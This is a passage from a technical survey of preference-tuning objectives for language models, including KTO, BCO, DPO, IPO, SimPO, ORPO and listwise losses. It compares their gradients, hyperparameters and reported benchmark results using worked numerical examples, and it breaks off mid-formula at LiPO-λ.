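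The weight w(x) corrects for good and bad labels coming from different kinds of prompts. If users praise a model's writing and complain about its code, most good labels belong to writing prompts and most bad labels to coding prompts. The policy can then reduce the loss by making all its usual answers to coding prompts less likely. BCO trains a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label is good, and weights each bad example by the predicted odds of a good label. A bad example gets a weight of 9 if its prompt has a 90% chance of a good label, as a writing prompt might, and 0.11 if the chance is 10%, as for a coding prompt. After weighting, the bad examples have roughly the same mix of topics as the good ones.

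Direct reward optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns the missing term for each prompt. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues group it with KTO and BCO as methods for unpaired responses. Its loss is

L = ½ [r(x, y) − V(x) − βρ]²

DRO trains on single responses with numerical rewards. V(x) is a learned estimate of β log Z(x), usually from a second network. The gradient is zero when the reward equals V(x) + βρ. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, V(x) = 1.62 makes the loss zero for both responses at the best policy. If each prompt has only one response, V(x) could match the reward exactly and leave the policy unchanged. DRO therefore depends on V(x) having similar values for similar prompts.

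### KTO step by step

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and become less sensitive to changes further from that point. KTO applies the theory to responses, with the log-ratio in place of money.

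The reference point is z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. Calculating it properly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. The training code instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt and averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero. For example, mismatched log-ratios of 3, −1, 4 and 2 give z₀ = 2. The correctly matched responses would give a poor estimate because annotators often picked them for being unusually good or bad. The mismatched estimate is still biased, since a response to another prompt is not one the policy would normally write. Training treats z₀ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

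KTO then gives each response a value v and subtracts it from the weight of its class:

- good response: v = λ_D σ(β(ρ − z₀)), and L = λ_D − v
- bad response: v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − ρ)), and L = λ_U − v

The subscripts stand for desirable and undesirable. With both weights at 1, β = 0.1 and z₀ = 2, A's loss is 0.354 and C's is 0.332, for a total of 0.686. Raising both log-ratios by 10, which adds 1 to both scores, changes the total to 0.742.

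KTO's gradient for a response is proportional to σ(1 − σ), as in APO-zero, so it is largest at z₀ and approaches zero far from it in either direction. When SFT on the same good responses comes first, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the estimate of z₀ to fall quickly towards zero and suggest fixing it at zero. With z₀ = 0, equal weights and paired data, KTO's loss for a pair equals APO-zero's plus 1, so a paper that reports both methods under these conditions has tested the same objective twice.

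Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, checked which of 33 methods reduce to a common pairwise form. KTO and BCO did not. In KTO, a pair's weight depends on both the margin and where its responses lie relative to the reference point.

The class weights matter most when one label is rare. With one good example for every ten bad ones and equal weights, the bad examples dominate, and training mostly makes responses less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that λ_D n_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U n_U, where n is the number of examples in each class. At one to ten, this means a λ_D of 10 to 15 with λ_U at 1. This balances the totals, but an example wrongly labelled good then does at least ten times as much damage as it would with equal weights.

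The best ratio also varies with the data. It was 4:3 on imbalanced data drawn from three datasets of human preferences, and 1:1 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. Even with balanced data, poorly chosen weights can greatly reduce accuracy. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved λ_D on UltraFeedback, accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. A fair comparison therefore has to include the weights in KTO's hyperparameter search.

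### Experiments with KTO

In their original experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split every preference pair into a good and a bad example and compared KTO with DPO on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers against the SFT targets. The two methods performed about equally well after SFT, but without it KTO was significantly better on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

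To test imbalance, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and KTO still beat DPO. To test unpaired data, they trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations rated by volunteers, and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO trained on this subset won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets. With the full data, KTO won 65.2% and DPO won 60.0%. The 90% confidence intervals are nearly 4 points either way, so the lead of KTO with one response per prompt over DPO could be chance. The gap between the full-data versions was larger with human judges, who preferred KTO's answers to the targets 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

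These tests removed the pairs, but the labels still came from comparisons, and the good and bad examples covered similar prompts. Jung and colleagues used data closer to real feedback. They built three datasets from UltraFeedback, each containing one model's responses, and labelled responses with the top helpfulness score good and the rest bad. This gave the two classes different mixes of tasks. KTO failed to improve a model with 1.6 billion parameters on two of the three datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. In another test, where one task supplied most of the bad labels, the model did worse on that task after KTO than after SFT alone.

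On ordinary pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, Jung and colleagues found that KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. But they used the same learning rate for every method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, so the shared rate may partly explain KTO's smaller gain.

The two groups also disagree about whether the logarithm helps. Jung and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss with a shift roughly matched DPO and did at least as well as KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced KTO's value function with its logarithm, which makes it a sigmoid loss with a reference point, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Neither group tuned the learning rate separately for the two forms, so it is still unclear which is better.

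D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results suggest that whether KTO or DPO works better depends on the training data. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and with a paired version of KTO on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts, and measured accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Averaged over training, KTO scored lower than DPO on the two datasets where a judge had picked the better of two existing responses, and higher on the two where GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, had written or revised the chosen response. The pattern was the same on both versions of the benchmark.

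### Controlling the probability of good responses

Besides cheaper data, the main argument for pointwise losses is that they can make good responses more likely in absolute terms. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can decrease even when the chosen response becomes less likely, which often happens during training. This could be especially harmful in mathematics, where the chosen response is often the correct answer.

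Chen and colleagues trained two Mistral models on preference pairs for reasoning tasks and found that the probability of chosen responses rose with NCA and fell with DPO. The larger model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 56.3% after SFT, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. The smaller model's average was 24.5% after SFT, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA, and the gain from NCA came mostly from two sets of simple word problems. The smaller model did better with DPO than with NCA on HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

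NCA's advantage in general chat is harder to attribute to the loss. A model trained with NCA on four rated responses per prompt won 59.4% of direct comparisons with a model trained with DPO on two. But when Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model on the same four responses, pairing the best with each of the others, it won 58.1% against the two-response DPO model.

The evidence from Cal-DPO also depends on the quality of the DPO baseline. Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral, on UltraFeedback. GSM8K accuracy was 28.1% after SFT, 21.8% after DPO and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained a Zephyr SFT model on UltraFeedback, but in their tests DPO raised accuracy from 39.0% to 40.0%. Prompting and scoring can explain the different SFT accuracies, but not why DPO lowered accuracy in only one of the studies. That drop accounts for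 6.3 points of Cal-DPO's 13.1-point lead over DPO.

Raising the probability of chosen responses isn't always desirable either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers typically rate 9 out of 10, trained on pairs rated 8 and 6. Imitating the chosen responses would make it worse. About 80% of the chosen responses in their UltraFeedback data came from models weaker than the one they were training. They therefore designed a second loss, APO-down, which lowers both responses but the rejected one more:

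L = σ(s_w) − σ(s_w − s_l)

On that data, APO-down's best checkpoint improved MixEval-Hard accuracy by 2.7 points and APO-zero's by 0.8. On pairs where GPT-4 Turbo had revised the model's own answers, APO-zero's best checkpoint gained 7.65 points and APO-down's lost about 1. These gains are probably too high, because the researchers used MixEval-Hard to pick the best of 18 checkpoints. They also used the same β and learning rate for every preference loss. Still, their argument predicts the reversal. A response labelled "good" has to be better than what the policy already writes, which can't be inferred from a comparison with some other response.

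### Converting between pairs and single labels

Most public preference datasets contain pairs, so researchers usually test pointwise methods by splitting each pair into one good and one bad example. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call this a naive assumption. Suppose that a judge prefers A to B and B to C. Splitting these pairs labels B bad in one example and good in the other. With equal weights, KTO's two gradients on B's score cancel, even if that score is above A's. A pairwise loss would keep adjusting the scores until A's was above B's and B's was above C's.

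Splitting pairs also makes the task easier in one respect, because every prompt appears once with each label. The classes are therefore balanced and cover the same topics, which prevents the mismatch that caused trouble for KTO in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

Ratings of single responses often can't be converted into preference pairs. DPO needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. If a chat service gives one answer to each prompt and collects one rating, 100,000 ratings may not yield a single pair. A developer could generate second answers and pay for comparisons, but that would mean collecting new data.

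A test on paired data therefore shows which loss makes better use of pairs, but it does not test the setting KTO was designed for, where DPO cannot run. Recent comparisons still have this limitation. Gorbatovski and colleagues use only pairs, and their pointwise group does not include KTO. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, include KTO but create its labels by splitting pairs. In one of their tests, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise news using synthetic pairs, in which a larger model wrote the chosen summary and the rejected one came from the dataset. The win rate was 83.0% with KTO, 78.5% with DPO and 83.4% with SFT on the chosen summaries alone, so KTO gained nothing over SFT by also using the rejected summaries.

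A test of KTO's intended use would need ratings that users gave to single responses, with the imbalance and topic differences left in. SFT on the good responses, the sigmoid loss and BCO would be essential baselines. DPO could be included only if its training pairs cost as much to collect as the ratings.

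## Pairwise objectives: DPO and the methods built on it

A pairwise loss does not need to set a reward level for each prompt, but it also does not control that level. Training can therefore widen the gap between a good and a bad response while making both less likely.

DPO is the default baseline because nearly every later pairwise method alters some part of its loss. Write h for the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response, ρ_w − ρ_l. The margin is βh, and the loss is

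L = −log σ(βh)

Its gradient with respect to h has magnitude β · σ(−βh). The factor σ(−βh) is the probability that the implicit reward gives to the wrong order, so a pair counts for less once the policy ranks it correctly. With β = 0.1, the three responses from the worked example give:

| Pair | h | Margin | Loss | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.354 |
| A over C | 13 | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.214 |
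| B over C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.332 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that pushing every pair apart equally, without this weight, can make the model produce degenerate text. They use the SFT model that wrote the responses as the reference policy. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses so that the reference policy gives reasonable probabilities to the data. A DPO baseline that skips this fine-tuning differs from the method they proposed.

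### Logistic, squared and hinge losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write a whole family of losses as f(βh), where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. Three well-known methods belong to it:

- DPO (logistic): log(1 + e^(−βh))
- IPO (squared): (h − 1/(2β))²
- SLiC (hinge): max(0, 1 − βh)

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes h upwards when β = 0.1, as a multiple of its push at h = 0. A negative value means training lowers h.

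| h | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.76 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −3 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −9 | 0 |

DPO's gradient shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero. IPO's gradient reaches zero at h = 1/(2β), which is 5 here, and reverses beyond that point. SLiC's gradient is constant until h reaches 1/β and zero after that. In the example, DPO would widen all three gaps and IPO would narrow them all. SLiC would widen the gaps for A over B and B over C, but A over C would contribute no gradient.

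IPO's target addresses a weakness described in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). If annotators always prefer one response to another, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large β is. Unanimous data are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. Even with three annotators per pair, if 80% of people prefer a response, all three will choose it 51% of the time. A separately trained reward model usually underfits such data, which keeps the difference finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early can partly replace it.

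Azar and colleagues therefore changed what the policy maximises. In IPO, it is the probability of beating a response from the policy that produced the data, minus β times the KL divergence. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. The same algebra as for DPO gives the best value of h for two responses: the difference between their probabilities of winning, divided by β. IPO fits h to this value by squared error, with the observed label (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) in place of the unknown probabilities. Each pair counts once in each order, which gives

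(h − 1/β)² + h² = 2(h − 1/(2β))² + a constant

and hence the target of 1/(2β).

Suppose many people label one pair and 80% choose the same response. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss is smallest at h = 13.9 and the IPO loss at h = 3. At 99% agreement, these values are 46.0 and 4.9. At 100%, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, while the IPO loss is smallest at h = 5.

A bounded target can leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens at zero IPO loss whenever the rejected response's log-probability under the reference policy exceeds the chosen response's by more than the target. In the example where A is preferred to B, the reference log-probabilities are −48 for A and −32 for B, a gap of 16. IPO would reduce the gap by its target of 5, to 11, leaving B about 60,000 times as likely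 as A. Part of the original gap exists only because B is shorter.

Comparing these losses at the same β is unfair, partly because papers define β differently. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the IPO loss as (βh − ½)², which has the same target as the original but a gradient 100 times smaller when β = 0.1. Tang and colleagues write it as (βh − 1)², which doubles the target to 1/β. The comparison would still be unfair if every paper used the same definition. Tang and colleagues expand the losses around h = 0, where training starts. Near that point, the DPO loss behaves like (βh − 2)²/8, a squared loss with a target of 2/β, or 20 when β = 0.1. IPO has a smaller target, so at the same β it holds the policy much closer to the reference.

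Tang and colleagues tested this on summarisation, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model supplying the "true" preferences. They trained with six loss functions over a range of β and measured quality against KL divergence. All six reached a similar peak at a similar divergence, but the squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and most of the others at about 10. In a second evaluation, where the language model PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. The study tests the loss function directly, but on only one task.

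Zhao and colleagues found a small disadvantage for IPO after searching its settings separately. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and reported a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, replacing DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss lowered this rate from 41.9% to 39.5% with GPT-4 as judge, but raised it from 57.8% to 58.1% with Llama 3 70B as judge. The loss may not have been the only change. They trained with the TRL library, and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that TRL's version of IPO averages log-probabilities over tokens.

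SLiC also exists in more than one version. *AMaPO* (2025) gives one formula with a reference policy and one without. The version without a reference adds an SFT term. According to the gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024), once the margin is large enough, the gradient on the rejected response vanishes, but the SFT term keeps raising the probability of the chosen one. A paper that reports a result for "SLiC" has to specify which loss it used.

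### What the variants change

Most variants keep the logistic loss and change something else. The table lists the changes and the runs that would isolate them.

| Method | Changes from DPO | Comparison that isolates them |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Length normalisation, no reference policy, target margin γ | DPO, length-normalised DPO, SimPO with γ = 0, full SimPO |
| ORPO | No reference policy, log-odds score, SFT term | SimPO with γ = 0 and the same SFT term |
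| AlphaPO | SimPO's changes and a reshaped score | SimPO |
| f-DPO | Another divergence in place of KL | DPO, with β tuned for each divergence |
| R-DPO | A term for the difference in length | DPO |
| CPO | No reference policy, SFT term | DPO with the SFT term, and CPO without it |
| RRHF | Hinge loss, average log-probability, no reference policy, SFT term | SimPO with γ = 0 and the same SFT term |
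| Conservative and robust DPO | An assumed rate of wrong labels | DPO on data with a known share of labels flipped |
| Mallows-DPO, β-DPO | β varies by pair or batch | DPO with the best constant β, and with the varying values shuffled |

**SimPO.** Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the loss

L = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

The SimPO paper argues that training should compare the model's own probabilities, because the model generates text from those, without a reference policy. After DPO training, almost half the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. B over C is such a pair. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's losses are 0.69 for A over B, 0.97 for A over C and 1.70 for B over C. SimPO would therefore weight B over C most heavily, whereas DPO would give the most weight to A over B.

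Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's components one at a time. On a Mistral 7B model, full SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5%. This fell to 16.8% without the target margin and 11.9% without length normalisation, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without normalisation, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. These runs show that SimPO needs normalisation, but they don't test whether normalisation alone would improve DPO.

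Zhao and colleagues ran that missing comparison. Dividing each log-ratio in DPO by the response's length raised the win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% with GPT-4 as judge and from 57.8% to 61.4% with Llama 3 70B, and made answers about 10% shorter. However, when they tuned plain DPO further for a later comparison, it reached 43.7% and 60.1%, which reduces the gain from normalisation to 0.6 and 1.2 points. The standard error of each GPT-4 win rate is about 0.8 points, so the 0.6-point gain could be chance.

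The same study suggests a reason why γ helps SimPO when it had only hurt DPO. In length-normalised DPO, the reference policy subtracts a different amount from each pair's margin, while SimPO subtracts the same γ from every margin, so γ acts as a crude substitute for the reference. Mixing the two raised length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%, although a SimPO run with further tuning reached 48.4%.

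Dropping the reference policy also saves computation. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 20% less training time and 10% less memory than an ordinary DPO implementation. They add that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the reference probabilities were calculated separately.

**ORPO.** With p for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the loss is

L = −log p_w − λ log σ(log-odds of y_w − log-odds of y_l)

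Zhao and colleagues show that for small margins, ORPO's preference term is close to SimPO's with γ = 0 and β = 1/(1 − p_l). This β is 1.40 if C is the rejected response and 1.29 if B is. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO works best with a β between 2 and 2.5. ORPO users can change the weight of the preference term through λ, but they can't change this scaling inside it. ORPO and DPO may also differ in the number of training stages, since ORPO can start from a model without SFT.

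AlphaPO replaces SimPO's β log p with β(1 − p^(−α))/α. The two expressions become equal as α approaches zero, while a positive α magnifies differences between unlikely responses. DPO is the wrong control for testing the effect of this replacement, because AlphaPO also differs from DPO in everything that SimPO changed.

f-DPO keeps the reference policy but penalises distance from it with another divergence. As Raheja and Pochhi describe, an f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Maximising reward minus β times this penalty gives an implicit reward of β f′(u) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in a pair as before. The usual KL penalty gives DPO's score. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives β log(2u/(1 + u)), which can never exceed 0.07 when β = 0.1. Once a chosen response is much more likely than under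 the reference, raising it further hardly changes the loss, so the remaining gains have to come from lowering the rejected one. The reversed KL divergence, whose score −β/u separates C sharply from A and B in the example, belongs to the same family. These scores differ so much in scale that a shared β would make comparisons between them meaningless.

**R-DPO.** This method discourages long answers by subtracting α|y| from the reward that the policy maximises. Solving for the original reward moves the term to the other side with a plus sign, so the loss is

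L = −log σ(βh + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

Meng and colleagues give this form, with a plus sign before the length term, but Yuan and colleagues and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* have a minus sign. The method works only with the plus sign. A has 20 more tokens than B, so with α = 0.01 the plus sign reduces the weight on A over B from 0.354 to 0.310, and a preference that length might explain has less effect on training. The minus sign raises the weight to 0.401, which rewards length.

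Setting α to zero in R-DPO gives DPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the α term. In Meng and colleagues' four setups, R-DPO's length-controlled win rate differed from DPO's by +2.3, +0.5, −0.6 and +0.8 points, which is at most a small advantage.

**An added SFT term.** CPO applies the logistic loss to plain log-probabilities and adds −λ log π(y_w|x). Its preference term equals the DPO loss with a reference policy that gives both responses the same probability. This puts long responses at a disadvantage. For A over B with β = 0.1, the preference term is 1.31, against 0.438 for DPO, mostly because A is twice as long as B. RRHF reduces this problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

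Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of the SFT term by adding it to length-normalised DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 as judge and from 61.4% to 60.4% with Llama 3 70B. Their data came from the model they were training, so it had little new to learn from imitating the chosen responses. The term might help more when a stronger model writes those responses.

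**Noisy labels.** Conservative and robust DPO assume that a share ε of labels is wrong:

- conservative: L = −(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)
- robust: L = [−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)]/(1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO stops increasing the margin on a pair when the policy's confidence in the label reaches 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.1 is a margin of 2.2. Robust DPO keeps increasing it, and at the same ε its weight on a pair never falls below 0.125. It is justified statistically because its loss, averaged over random label errors, equals the DPO loss on correct labels. With one label per pair, this depends on wrong labels elsewhere in the data cancelling the excess push.

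Flipping a known share of labels tests whether either method handles noise. A gain on ordinary data would be harder to interpret because conservative DPO also limits the margin, as IPO does, so IPO is a useful second control.

Mallows-DPO and β-DPO make DPO's β adaptive. Mallows-DPO multiplies the margin for each pair by a factor based on how uncertain the reference policy is about the next tokens. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch according to the average gap in implicit reward. Both methods change the typical size of β, so a fair DPO baseline needs its own search over constant values. Shuffling the adaptive values among pairs would test whether it matters which pair gets which value. When Zhao and colleagues added the Mallows factor to DPO, the length-controlled win rate fell by 0.7 points with one judge and rose by 2.3 points with the other.

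ODPO gives each pair its own target margin, equal to the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, so it uses information that DPO does not have. Comparing ODPO with a version of DPO that has the same target margin for every pair would show whether the individual margins help.

### Why good responses can become less likely

In the earlier example where A is preferred to C, the log-ratios are 8 and −5 and the DPO loss is 0.241. If training lowers the log-ratios to 3 and −15, the loss falls to 0.153, even though A becomes about 150 times less likely.

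Yuan and colleagues explain why training tends to move both responses in the same direction. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. To a first approximation, one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by amounts proportional to

- chosen: ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l
- rejected: g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²

The dot product g_w · g_l is large when the responses are similar, because the same parameters then affect both. For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected one by −2.4. The margin grows by 1.8, but both responses become less likely. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more likely, which is a problem when the rejected response is dangerous.

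Yuan and colleagues derive a more detailed result for pairs that differ in a single token. A DPO step makes the chosen token more likely at that position. It doesn't change the probabilities of the identical tokens before it, but it makes the identical tokens after it less likely in the chosen response. They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, "positive" or "negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same phrase, the chosen answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when the phrase was longer. The first-order formula doesn't fully explain this fall, since it still predicted a rise for these chosen answers.

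They also trained Mistral 7B with nine methods on a dataset of human preferences between summaries. With DPO and R-DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries tended to fall. The average log-probabilities also fell with SimPO and IPO, so setting a target for the margin does not prevent the decline. The chosen summaries became more likely with CPO, RRHF and SLiC, which all include an SFT term.

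The fall can be desirable when the policy already writes better answers, so its effect depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, note that a model can rank the pairs in its dataset better while moving probability to worse responses outside it. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.4 and a bad response outside the dataset 0.2. If training changes these to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75, the DPO loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the policy now gives the bad response three times in four. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by win rate, not by loss.

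Meng and colleagues' experiments with SimPO's target margin, γ, show a similar conflict. As they raised γ, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the average log-probability of chosen responses fell. The win rate rose at first and then declined.

An SFT term is the simplest remedy, because it adds to the push on the chosen response alone. In the example with gradients of lengths 1 and 2, the chosen response becomes more likely once its push is more than 1.6 times as strong as the rejected one's. Above 2.5 times, the rejected response becomes more likely too. The weight is hard to set because DPO's push shrinks during training and the SFT push does not. For A over C, an SFT term with λ = 0.1 already outweighs DPO, pushing on A's log-probability with a strength of 0.1 against DPO's 0.021.

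DPOP, another variant of DPO, adds its penalty only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference policy. This interferes less, but it also allows a response to lose all the probability it gained earlier in training. In the example, the penalty would not affect A until its log-probability had fallen from −40 to −48.

Yuan and colleagues propose two other remedies. The first divides each response's gradient by its norm before subtracting. To first order, this raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, unless their gradients point in the same direction. Computing the two gradients separately takes more compute than computing them together. The second remedy applies the loss only to tokens that distinguish the responses, so it depends on identifying those tokens correctly.

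### When two objectives are the same

Some of these variants may be the same method under different names. Gaikwad looked for duplicates by reducing each objective to a standard form with three parts: a score for each response, a weight for each prompt, and a function applied to the resulting margin. Gaikwad could reduce 25 of the 33 objectives, and these had only 14 distinct forms. The largest group sharing a form contains DPO and nine others, including conservative DPO, robust DPO and self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which was derived from game theory. SimPO and ORPO form another group.

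"Equivalent" here means only that, given unlimited data, two objectives lead to the same ranking of responses and the same best decisions. Gaikwad warns that their gradients, speed of training and behaviour on finite data can all differ. The analysis also ignores where the responses come from, so rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) is in DPO's group even though its purpose is to train on a different selection of responses.

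Some of the groupings are doubtful even under this definition. The standard form requires a function that always rises or always falls as the margin grows. IPO's squared loss falls until the margin reaches its target and then rises, and conservative DPO's loss also has a minimum, so neither should qualify. At a margin of 3, DPO keeps widening the margin, while conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 narrows it. SimPO and ORPO rank responses in the same order, but only ORPO has an SFT term, which changes the optimal policy.

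Gaikwad writes SPPO with the same margin as DPO, but Yuan and colleagues give it separate squared terms for the chosen and rejected responses. In that form, SPPO fails the constant-shift test, so it is a pointwise method. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation experiment, SPPO made chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, whereas DPO tended to make both less likely.

Gaikwad's analysis is still a useful warning about long tables of baselines. R-DPO with a small α and conservative DPO with a small ε are almost the same as DPO, so a new method that beats all three has shown little more than if it had beaten DPO alone. Any weakness in the shared setup, such as a poor learning rate, affects all three results. Near-duplicates can also make the best baseline look too strong. If the scores of five equivalent baselines vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best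 of them will score on average about 1.2 points above their true level.

A better table would have one well-tuned baseline for each real difference between methods, such as the reference policy, length normalisation or the SFT term. A near-duplicate is worth its own row when the experiment tests the feature that distinguishes it. For example, conservative DPO is worth including when the data has flipped labels. Plain DPO needs the most careful tuning, since six of the eight alternatives in Meng and colleagues' comparison had a lower length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four setups.

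## Listwise objectives: learning from ranked sets of responses

A ranking of eight responses contains 28 pairwise preferences, so DPO can learn from a ranked list once it is split into pairs. Listwise objectives instead use the whole ranking at once. The argument for them is that splitting loses information, because a pairwise loss treats each pair in isolation from the other responses. The experiments are hard to interpret, since many of them give the listwise method more responses per prompt than they give DPO.

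In the formulas below, the judge ranks response 1 best and response K worst. A response's score is its log-ratio times β. The example again uses responses A, B and C, which have scores of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5, and the judge ranks them in that order.

### List-MLE: a ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to lists. It imagines a judge who picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each stage, a response's chance of being the pick is its share of the exponentiated rewards still in the list. The term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage, so the implicit reward can replace the true one. The loss is the negative log-probability of the whole ranking:

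L = −Σₖ log[exp(sₖ)/Σ_{j≥k} exp(sⱼ)]

Ranking researchers call this list-MLE, for maximum likelihood estimation. In the example, the exponentiated scores are 2.23, 1.22 and 0.61.

1. A competes with B and C. Its share is 2.23/4.05 = 0.549, and the loss is 0.600.
2. B competes with C. Its share is 1.22/1.83 = 0.668, and the loss is 0.403.

The total is 1.003. The scores therefore give this ranking a probability of 0.37, compared with 1/6 if all orders were equally likely.

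B loses the first stage and wins the second, so its two pushes nearly cancel. List-MLE pushes A up with a strength of 0.451, B up with 0.030 and C down with 0.481. DPO on all three pairs pushes A up with 0.569, B down with 0.023 and C down with 0.546. The two losses have almost the same effect on a list this short.

Rafailov and colleagues presented this loss as an extension of DPO, and preference ranking optimisation (PRO) also uses it. Liu and colleagues treat Plackett–Luce DPO and PRO as one method. But Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) note in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* that the two have different reward functions, so a table row labelled "PRO" may test only PRO's loss, combined with DPO's score.

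List-MLE cannot represent a tie. Suppose A and B are equally good and the dataset puts them in an arbitrary order. Training pushes A up with a strength of 0.451 if A comes first, and down with a strength of 0.335 if B comes first. A pairwise method can leave out the tied pair.

### Softmax cross-entropy and InfoNCA

The softmax loss gives each response a weight w, with the weights summing to 1, and compares these weights with the shares of the exponentiated scores:

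L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log[exp(sᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)]

It is lowest when every share equals its weight. If the best response has all the weight, only the first stage of list-MLE remains.

Liu and colleagues set each weight to the response's label divided by the sum of the labels. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would drive the shares away from the weights.) If A, B and C have labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights are 0.563, 0.375 and 0.063, while the current shares are 0.549, 0.301 and 0.150. The loss is 0.906. Training pushes A up with a strength of 0.013 and B up with 0.074, which narrows the gap between them. The gap between their log shares is currently 0.6, and the loss is lowest when it is log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41.

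Chen and colleagues' InfoNCA, the listwise companion of NCA, uses the same loss but sets the weights by a softmax over rating/α, so the ideal gap between two scores is the difference in ratings divided by α. With α = 0.1, the weights in the example would be 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003, and the ideal gaps would be 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues treat their softmax baseline as equivalent to Chen and colleagues' method, but the two methods can have very different optimal policies for the same labels.

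### Losses built on a ranking metric

Search engineers often measure a ranking by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Each item contributes a gain, G = 2^label − 1, divided by log₂(1 + position), so a good item counts for more near the top. The gains of A, B and C are 0.866, 0.516 and 0.072, so the order A, B, C has a DCG of 0.866/1 + 0.516/1.585 + 0.072/2 = 1.227.

LiPO-λ uses this metric to weight pairs. Its lambda-loss is

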